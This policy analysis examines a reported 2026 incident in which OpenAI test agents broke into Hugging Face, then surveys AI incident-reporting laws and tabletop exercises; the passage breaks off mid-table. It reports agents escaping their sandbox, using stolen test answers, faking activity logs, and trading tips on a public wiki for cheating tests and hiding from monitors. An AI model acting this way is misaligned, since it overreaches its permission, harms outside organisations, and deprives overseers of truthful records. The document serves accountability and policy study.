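OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. After reading the notice, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Apparently, neither company realised at the time that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, which the company's agents had gone back to attacking after losing their access to Hugging Face. The alert eventually led OpenAI to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of the credentials because of a break-in on its systems. It also had the address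 of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face, a detail from the Black Hat talk that Willison (2026) picks out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have found out only when Hugging Face traced the server address, or not at all. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said afterwards that his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

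Users could replace their access tokens without knowing whose agents had broken in, but OpenAI urgently needed to know the agents were its own, because only it could switch them off. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had removed the intruder. This was true of its own systems, but OpenAI's agents kept working for another three days. People at OpenAI did not yet understand that the agents were still active, and nobody outside the company could have known.

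### From seven bullet points to 37 pages

OpenAI told the public within a day or so of connecting its models to the attack. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that a combination of its models had carried out the attack during an internal test, and described its findings as preliminary. By the next day the story was international news. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying there had been "a significant security incident".

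The Record pointed out that OpenAI's disclosure did not say what data the agents accessed or how long they had access before anyone detected them. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is defensible, because the alert of 19 July was internal, but many readers must have concluded that OpenAI caught its agents during the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before that alert. A careful reader would have noticed that OpenAI also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity before the two companies spoke.

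Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. Readers could have estimated the date from Hugging Face's first notice, which appeared on a Thursday and mentioned "a weekend".

On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its disclosure, reporting that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It did not name the services, but promised to notify their owners directly. The same day, an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, told Reuters that the agents had hacked something belonging to one of Modal's customers. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described this as the second company that OpenAI's system had hacked, which readers could easily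 mistake for a break-in at Modal itself. The next day, Hugging Face edited its account of the incident to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was intact. People who used the unnamed services could not tell whether the news concerned them, and in its August report OpenAI still referred to one of the services only as "Organization 1".

In a Black Hat talk on 5 August, OpenAI explained publicly for the first time how it had discovered its own involvement. It also revealed the outage in early July and the attack on its own systems. The talk was public, but it was a last-minute addition to a conference for security specialists, and most people who heard about it probably did so through the press or writers such as Willison.

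The final reports showed that the incident was larger than the public had known. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents were involved, when people had previously believed there were one or two. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. CyberScoop stressed that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in. These facts matter for judging OpenAI, and the public learned them five weeks after the story broke.

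### Reuters and the disputed dates

The first detailed account of how late OpenAI noticed came from anonymous sources. On 25 July, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the company had realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. According to the article, staff had spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, and Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. Reuters also reported earlier signs of strange behaviour, including notes an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

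A month later, OpenAI's report confirmed most of the Reuters story, including that the alert came on 19 July and the link on 20 July, and that there had been plenty of earlier signs. Reuters got some details wrong, or at least put them differently. It described a single agent, when there were hundreds, and dated the first communication between the companies to about 20 July, whereas OpenAI dates it to 17 July. OpenAI may have had other errors in mind, but because its denial didn't specify any, nobody outside the company could have known which parts of the story to disbelieve, and the denial cast doubt on the true parts as well.

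The other sources disagree about dates too:

- **Start of the attack.** Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July, but its co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters that the intrusion began on 11 July. The difference is mostly a matter of definition. On 9 July the agents took over the Modal customer's application, which they used as a base, and two days later they got into Hugging Face. Counting from 9 July would add two days to each of the public's waits.
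- **First contact.** Willison's timeline, which he drew from the Black Hat talk, has OpenAI contacting Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than the written report. Reuters' sources may have meant the first conversation about who was responsible.
- **OpenAI's realisation.** Fox Business summarised Reuters as saying that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after reading the notice. Reuters had written only that it was after that date, and the correct date was 20 July.

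These differences don't change the overall account, but they show that an ordinary reader could not have relied much on any single date before late August.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is by far the best evidence about what the agents did, but it contains much less about who knew what.

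OpenAI set the investigation's window at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records that the investigators read date from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gave the window as 7 to 13 July, which is close to the period that most of those records covered. The window excluded the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems that set off the alert of 19 July. The two sides also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs.

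Within those limits, OpenAI gave outside researchers generous access. Two from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at its offices over three visits, though they had planned to spend only two. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR admits that the agents doing the analysis made mistakes and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

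OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits to do the work. It also acknowledged that its judgement calls in drafting reflected a worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

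Critics thought the terms were too narrow. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. METR's candour about its limits answers some of this criticism, but the central problem remains that accounts of when OpenAI's staff saw each warning, and what they decided, come from OpenAI and Reuters' anonymous sources. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

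### Other companies start looking

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure had gaps, but it usefully led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days later, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. It examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic published the results on 30 July and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews.

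The earliest of the three incidents happened in April (Willison, 2026), so it went unreported for about three months. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic started looking, after which it took a week to find the incidents and tell the public.

Meta's case became public through the press instead. On 5 August, The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Meta model had broken into an unidentified company and altered its internal systems. Later that day, Meta blamed a mistake by an outside testing firm in a statement reported by The News. On 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to demand answers, still describing the victim as "undisclosed". Google did not disclose the Gemini hacks until September,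 when the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI had also kept quiet about an earlier episode. For roughly two months, its agents had used a largely dormant German wiki about programming as a message board, where they swapped tips for cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan reported that independent researchers had counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents, and that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators had started deleting the pages in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence was public, but it must have looked like spam to the few people who saw it.

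OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had found out. It argued that the case resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for disclosing them. Officials may have known more than the public, since the European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

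### Were the early notices right to be brief?

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defended the companies for updating their accounts of the incident as new facts came in. He thinks the real failure would be to change a claim silently, whereas a dated correction lets readers see what a company knew and when.

Much of the record supports him. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI, and a guess might have led everyone to blame the wrong culprit. On 21 July OpenAI could not have known that about 700 agents took part, because it took outside researchers with over a thousand transcripts to establish that. OpenAI dated its updates, so it passes Dubach's test. Hugging Face does a little worse, because Forlini described its correction about Modal as a quiet edit. If OpenAI had waited for complete evidence, Anthropic would probably have started its review in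 late August instead of late July, and the organisations that Claude had hacked would have gone another month without knowing.

The defence is weaker for facts that OpenAI already had. By 21 July it knew when its alert had gone off and when it had connected the alert to the attack. It had spent a day working with Hugging Face, which knew when the attack had ended. Responders had also linked the June alert to the same hacking test at the time, although whoever wrote the disclosure may not have known that. A slightly longer notice could have read: "The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. We received an alert about our agents on 19 July and connected the two on 20 July. We don't yet know how many agents were involved or whether they reached other services."

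That would have taken three sentences and no further investigation. Instead, readers learned most of it four days later from anonymous sources, and OpenAI told them the story was partly wrong. The company did not confirm the dates until August.

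## What must AI companies report, and would the public see it?

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July was voluntary, as were nearly all company statements about escaped agents that summer. Several laws require companies to report AI or cybersecurity incidents, but under most of them the report goes to a government office that keeps it confidential. The state laws written for frontier developers set a reporting threshold so high that, according to a California official, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet it.

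### The rules compared

Three US states have reporting laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and require reports of "critical safety incidents", which they define in almost identical words.

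The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports.

The remaining rules in the table cover cybersecurity in general and apply to an AI company only if it belongs to another category, such as companies listed on a US stock exchange. NIS2 is an EU directive covering sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. CIRCIA is a US law on critical infrastructure, and the SEC is the US securities regulator. China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents came into force in November 2025.

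| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Contents | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or any suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Anonymised annual summary for lawmakers, from 2027 |
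| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from establishing or reasonably believing that one has occurred, or 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | The same, from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours as in California | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Date, why it qualifies, short description | The same, by January 2029 |
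| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident, such as a death or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Harm, chain of events, model involved, response, cause | No public notice required |
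| NIS2 | Significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National cyber response team or regulator | At first, whether malice is suspected and whether other countries are affected. Later, severity, cause and remedies | Authorities may inform the public or order the organisation to do so |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Systems affected, method, impact | Anonymised findings each quarter |
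| SEC rule | Cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The SEC's public filing system | Nature, scope, timing, likely impact | The filing itself |
| China's 2025 measures | Incident graded "relatively major" or worse, for instance a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for other operators | Cyberspace regulators, sector regulators or police | Impact, measures taken, first view of the cause | No public notice required |

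Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting deadlines are not binding until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule and set a new target of May 2026. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters survey of US disclosure duties published in September 2026, does not mention CIRCIA, so the rule was probably not yet in force.

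New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to copy California's 15-day deadline, but legislators held out for 72 hours and got it, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The legislators also won a change in when the reporting period starts, which may matter more than the number of hours it lasts. California's period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, while New York's can start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company whose engineers and lawyers are still arguing about what happened may therefore have to file a report in New York but not in California.

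The state laws require very little information. A California report could consist of a date, two sentences and a yes or no about internal use. It would answer only part of the first of the six questions that an initial public statement should answer (what happened), and none of the others. Developers may send an amended report when they learn more, but don't have to.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

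Each state law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help to make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.
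3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, easily rules out the first three items on this list. As far as anyone knows, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

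The fourth applies only if an incident meets three conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the first, deception, was arguable. The agents had broken their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but one could say they had just used every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The second condition excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the exception probably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest to meet, because a break-in that hurt nobody falls far short of 50 deaths.

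That analysis needs updating because more information came out in August. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local noted in its summary of the investigations. Faking logs that a developer relies on to monitor its agents looks very much like what the first condition describes. The case that the third condition was met is also a bit stronger than it was in July. About 700 agents carried out autonomous cyberattacks and evaded control at the same time, and these are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the laws name. But the laws don't define how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material", or what to measure it against, so a company's lawyers could still reasonably advise it not to report.

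Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their full reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office kept its position in September, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

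The law covers deception, and its exclusion for tests applies only to tests designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made the law sound narrower, saying that it covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The laws fit the earlier hospital example even less well. An agent is altering appointments, but no patient has yet been harmed by missing a treatment. Unless the agent has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category requires, this is not a critical safety incident, so no reporting period has started. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The developer would have to report the incident once a patient had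 been injured.

Nobody outside a company can easily check how it applies these tests. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for having no systematic way of verifying compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

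### OpenAI's notice to the EU

OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. It probably did so because the EU's rules are different. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if no one is hurt. The code also lets a developer report when it only suspects that its model was involved.

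The European rules also have weaknesses. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Developers that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act, but the Act sets no reporting deadline in days for these models. Its definition of a serious incident centres on harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights. The Act regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market, so it may not cover an unreleased model. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

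Above all, nothing obliged the EU authorities to publish the notice. Europeans learned about the attack when everyone else did, from the two companies.

### If the breach had been reportable

Suppose that the hack had been reportable under all these laws, that all of them had been in force, and that OpenAI's obligations began on 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face. Reports would have been due in New York and Illinois by 23 July, in the EU by 25 July and in California by 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, two days before the earliest deadline.

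New York's "reasonable belief" test could have started the period earlier. The warnings inside OpenAI in May and early July might together have justified a reasonable belief that the models were evading their controls. But the law doesn't specify whether a company has "learned" something when two teams each know part of it and haven't spoken, so a court may have to decide.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, might have required a report on the attack, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required companies to report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own, even if nobody had yet been hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's wording fits the attack better than SB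 53's does. Companies would still have sent the reports to the state rather than to the public.

### What happens to a report

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The exemption covers the whole report, including parts that contain no trade secret or security detail, so a journalist could not use those laws to obtain even the report's date. The reporting portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* takes confidential submissions from developers and members of the public. Cal OES must review developers' submissions but can choose whether to review those from the public.

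Officials may pass reports on to other parts of government. In California and Illinois, they must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. None of the three laws expressly authorises officials to warn the public, and none requires a developer to tell the organisation its model has attacked. An emergency agency could presumably still warn the public under its ordinary powers, but the AI laws don't prompt it to.

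The annual summaries come too late to protect anyone. If an incident happens in Illinois in January 2027, the state's first summary could be two years away. The summary will anonymise the incident and combine it with others, and it goes to the governor and lawmakers, with no instruction to publish it more widely. So few companies train frontier models that readers will guess which one was involved, unless officials remove so much detail that there is little left to learn. California's first summary is due from January 2027 and could well be very short, since the best-known incident of 2026 did not qualify.

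These laws require developers to publish some information, including their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. They also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But they do not require developers to tell the public anything about an incident.

New York's new office may consider additional publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, without going back to the legislature. This could eventually lead to a duty to tell the public, but the office would first have to write the rule.

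All 50 US states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information have been exposed, as Merken and Scarcella explain. These laws protect people against identity theft and similar harms, so their deadlines are long. California allows 30 days in most cases, and the federal rule for health records allows up to 60. If the agent had opened patients' medical files while altering their appointments, the hospital could lawfully wait to tell them until weeks after the wrong appointment dates had passed.

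### Could any rule produce a public notice within a day?

None of the rules in the table guarantees a public report during an incident. China sets the shortest deadlines. An operator of critical infrastructure there has an hour to report to the authorities, but China's measures don't require anyone to tell the public.

NIS2 comes closest to providing for real-time public warnings. An organisation must send the authority an early warning within 24 hours. The authority may then inform the public, or order the organisation to do so, if people need to know in order to prevent a significant incident or deal with an ongoing one. It must consult the organisation first, but the rules still allow a public warning on the first day. NIS2 also requires organisations, where appropriate, to tell their customers without undue delay about incidents likely to disrupt the service they receive. For many purposes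 this is better than a press release because it reaches the people affected.

Whether the public learns of an incident then depends on whether the organisation is covered and whether the official chooses to act. An AI developer isn't covered merely because it trains models, though a hospital or an energy company that one of its agents attacked probably would be. The first report must also indicate whether the organisation suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which is hard to answer when the agent was trying to pass a test.

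The SEC's rule is the only one in the table that automatically makes an account of a specific incident public. A company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, but the US Attorney General can delay publication on grounds of national security or public safety. Hugging Face published its voluntary notice on Thursday 16 July. If it had been a listed company and had decided on Monday 13 July that the incident was material, its filing would have been due on Friday 17 July.

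The SEC also wrote its rule for companies that are victims of an incident. It defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or the information in them, so a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network might have nothing to file if its own network is unharmed. OpenAI's agents had also attacked OpenAI itself, so that incident would have met the definition, but the rule did not apply because OpenAI was a private company. Anthropic has since gone public, and the rule now covers it.

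A filing for investors describes the likely effect on the company's finances and operations. It would leave out much of what other people need to know, such as whether a patient should call the hospital.

### Why set the bar so high?

One of the four main arguments for narrow reporting duties is that a broad duty would bury officials in trivial reports and make them miss the serious ones. This worry is reasonable if companies must report every broken rule in every test, but much weaker if they must report only break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic's July review found only three of those, few enough for a state office to read every report.

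Cost is another concern. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that wider duties could become a "moat" protecting big developers from smaller rivals. But Kimura was talking about monitoring models throughout their development, which needs staff and computing power. Filling in a four-item form costs very little once a company knows what happened, and few small companies can afford to train a model above the legal threshold.

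Companies also worry about confidentiality, because a report might describe an unfixed flaw or reveal how an unreleased model works. Arnold and Llerena accept this concern and want clear rules to protect such information. But the concern is mainly about who may read a report, and it doesn't justify failing to write one. If anything, companies ought to be more comfortable with a lower reporting threshold because the states already promise secrecy.

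The argument about candour is harder to answer. A developer that monitors its models carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. If each discovery brings a report, an investigation and bad headlines, the careful developer ends up worse off than the careless one. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in tying reports to risk assessments that have no minimum standard, because a company could then avoid reporting by assessing less. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Nobody has yet tested whether this would keep developers candid. The voluntary system has the same fault, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

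The main reply to all four is that the present thresholds defeat the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena observe that if 50 people have died or $1 billion of property has been lost, the government and the public will already know. Reports are useful when they contain something surprising, such as a model with unexpected hacking skills or a safeguard that failed without causing damage. The fourth category is meant to catch such cases, but to know whether it must report, a company first has to decide whether there was deception and whether catastrophic risk has increased. Often only an investigation could answer those questions, and the report is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate.

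This reply seems right about the threshold, but it doesn't lead to a faster public warning. Arnold and Llerena think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have fairly relaxed deadlines so that engineers can concentrate on stopping the damage. When speed matters but a full report would get in the way, they propose a minimal notice first and the details later. They also want governments to be able to pass information to the public and to vulnerable companies where appropriate, which matters more to a patient with an appointment next week than how the threshold is worded.

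*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the law as a beginning, arguing that it lets governments gather evidence before they commit to stricter policies. But it concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Attempts to change the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, asking California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). On 3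 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by agents.

OpenAI's definition would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't have covered the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, since anyone could edit the wiki and the agents didn't need to steal anything confidential. As The Next Web and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe it, the request also included no duty to inform the public.

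Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the specific proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. But he found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". The company backed the bill only after Newsom signed it. The request also came in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little chance of passing anything.

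Since then, California has acted mostly on other parts of AI safety. In September, Newsom told state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). At an oversight hearing in October, lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that Newsom, who leaves office in January, is also planning an order to help agencies put new AI laws into effect faster.

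An order can speed up the agencies, but the four categories are written into the statute, so only new legislation can change them. Newsom's office defends SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. The law requires an annual review of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident.

No general federal law requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella mention a bill that would require companies to report such behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill is much closer to what Arnold and Llerena want than any of the state laws, because companies would have to report even if no one had been injured.

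Other federal proposals focus on control. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials could hardly use that power without a reporting system that gave them prompt information from the company. Senate negotiators have discussed requiring companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

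The Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The effect on reporting would depend on the final wording. Each state law already lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state has recognised that rule as at least roughly as strict, though New York would still receive a copy of each report. If Congress overrides the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, developers will owe American authorities even less information than they do now.

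## How much would governments and AI companies know while an incident is under way?

A reporting law can only make people report what they know. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet realise that the agents were its own, so it could not have reported that fact that day even under an immediate deadline. A government facing a larger and faster emergency might know even less. The most direct evidence about how officials would cope comes from tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts talk through their response to an invented crisis.

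### An attack with no known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research organisation RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

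In the first half, the players heard that a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody could tell the players who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

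All four groups got stuck on who was behind the attack, because the answer changed what they wanted to do about China, and a government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its help. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks.

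The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Much public advice doesn't depend on who is responsible either. For example, people in Los Angeles would need to know whether it was safe to get into a driverless taxi, and the answer would be the same for all three possible culprits.

Only two of the four groups chose to discuss how the public might react. In the first half they worried mainly about panic, which disaster researchers think is rare. In the second half they disagreed about what to ask the public to do. Some players thought civilians might have to help, possibly by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group settled the question, but both thought good messaging would be essential and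 wanted plans for it.

Disagreement about what people should do is worrying, because that guidance is the most helpful part of a warning. Officials who haven't decided whether people should smash their delivery robots or leave them alone will probably send an alert with no guidance, or let two agencies send opposite instructions.

The exercise is weak evidence about how hard it would be to identify an attacker, because RAND's designers decided in advance that nobody would know who it was. It is better evidence about what experienced people do when they don't know, though a real committee would have more time than the exercise's two hours, as well as its own staff and intelligence reports.

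### Depending on the developer

In RAND's European exercises, officials knew who the culprit was but were still short of information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) was published on 1 July 2026, ten days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members.

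In the story, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

The officials knew which model the criminals were using, but they could not reliably judge how dangerous it was because they had to rely on whatever risk assessments the developer volunteered. The developer had a motive to play down the problem. So did the government, because acting against a company it had publicly backed meant admitting a mistake. In a real incident, the public might have to get its information from two organisations that both have reason to understate the danger. The open-weight model was harder to monitor, and the government no longer had the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

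The officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. This fits the research on alerts, which supports limiting a warning to the people it concerns. But targeting a warning requires officials to know who is most exposed, and Shamir and colleagues also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how vulnerable their infrastructure was. A government without that assessment might send its warning to the wrong people.

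### Whose agent is it?

Attribution is hard partly because nothing forces an agent to identify itself. The address the traffic comes from is often the best clue, but it may lead to an innocent third party. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an application belonging to a customer of another company. Some agents on the German wiki used account names referring to OpenAI, but investigators can't rely on agents to do this.

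The records that would settle the matter are usually in one company's hands. The table shows roughly how the knowledge is divided.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
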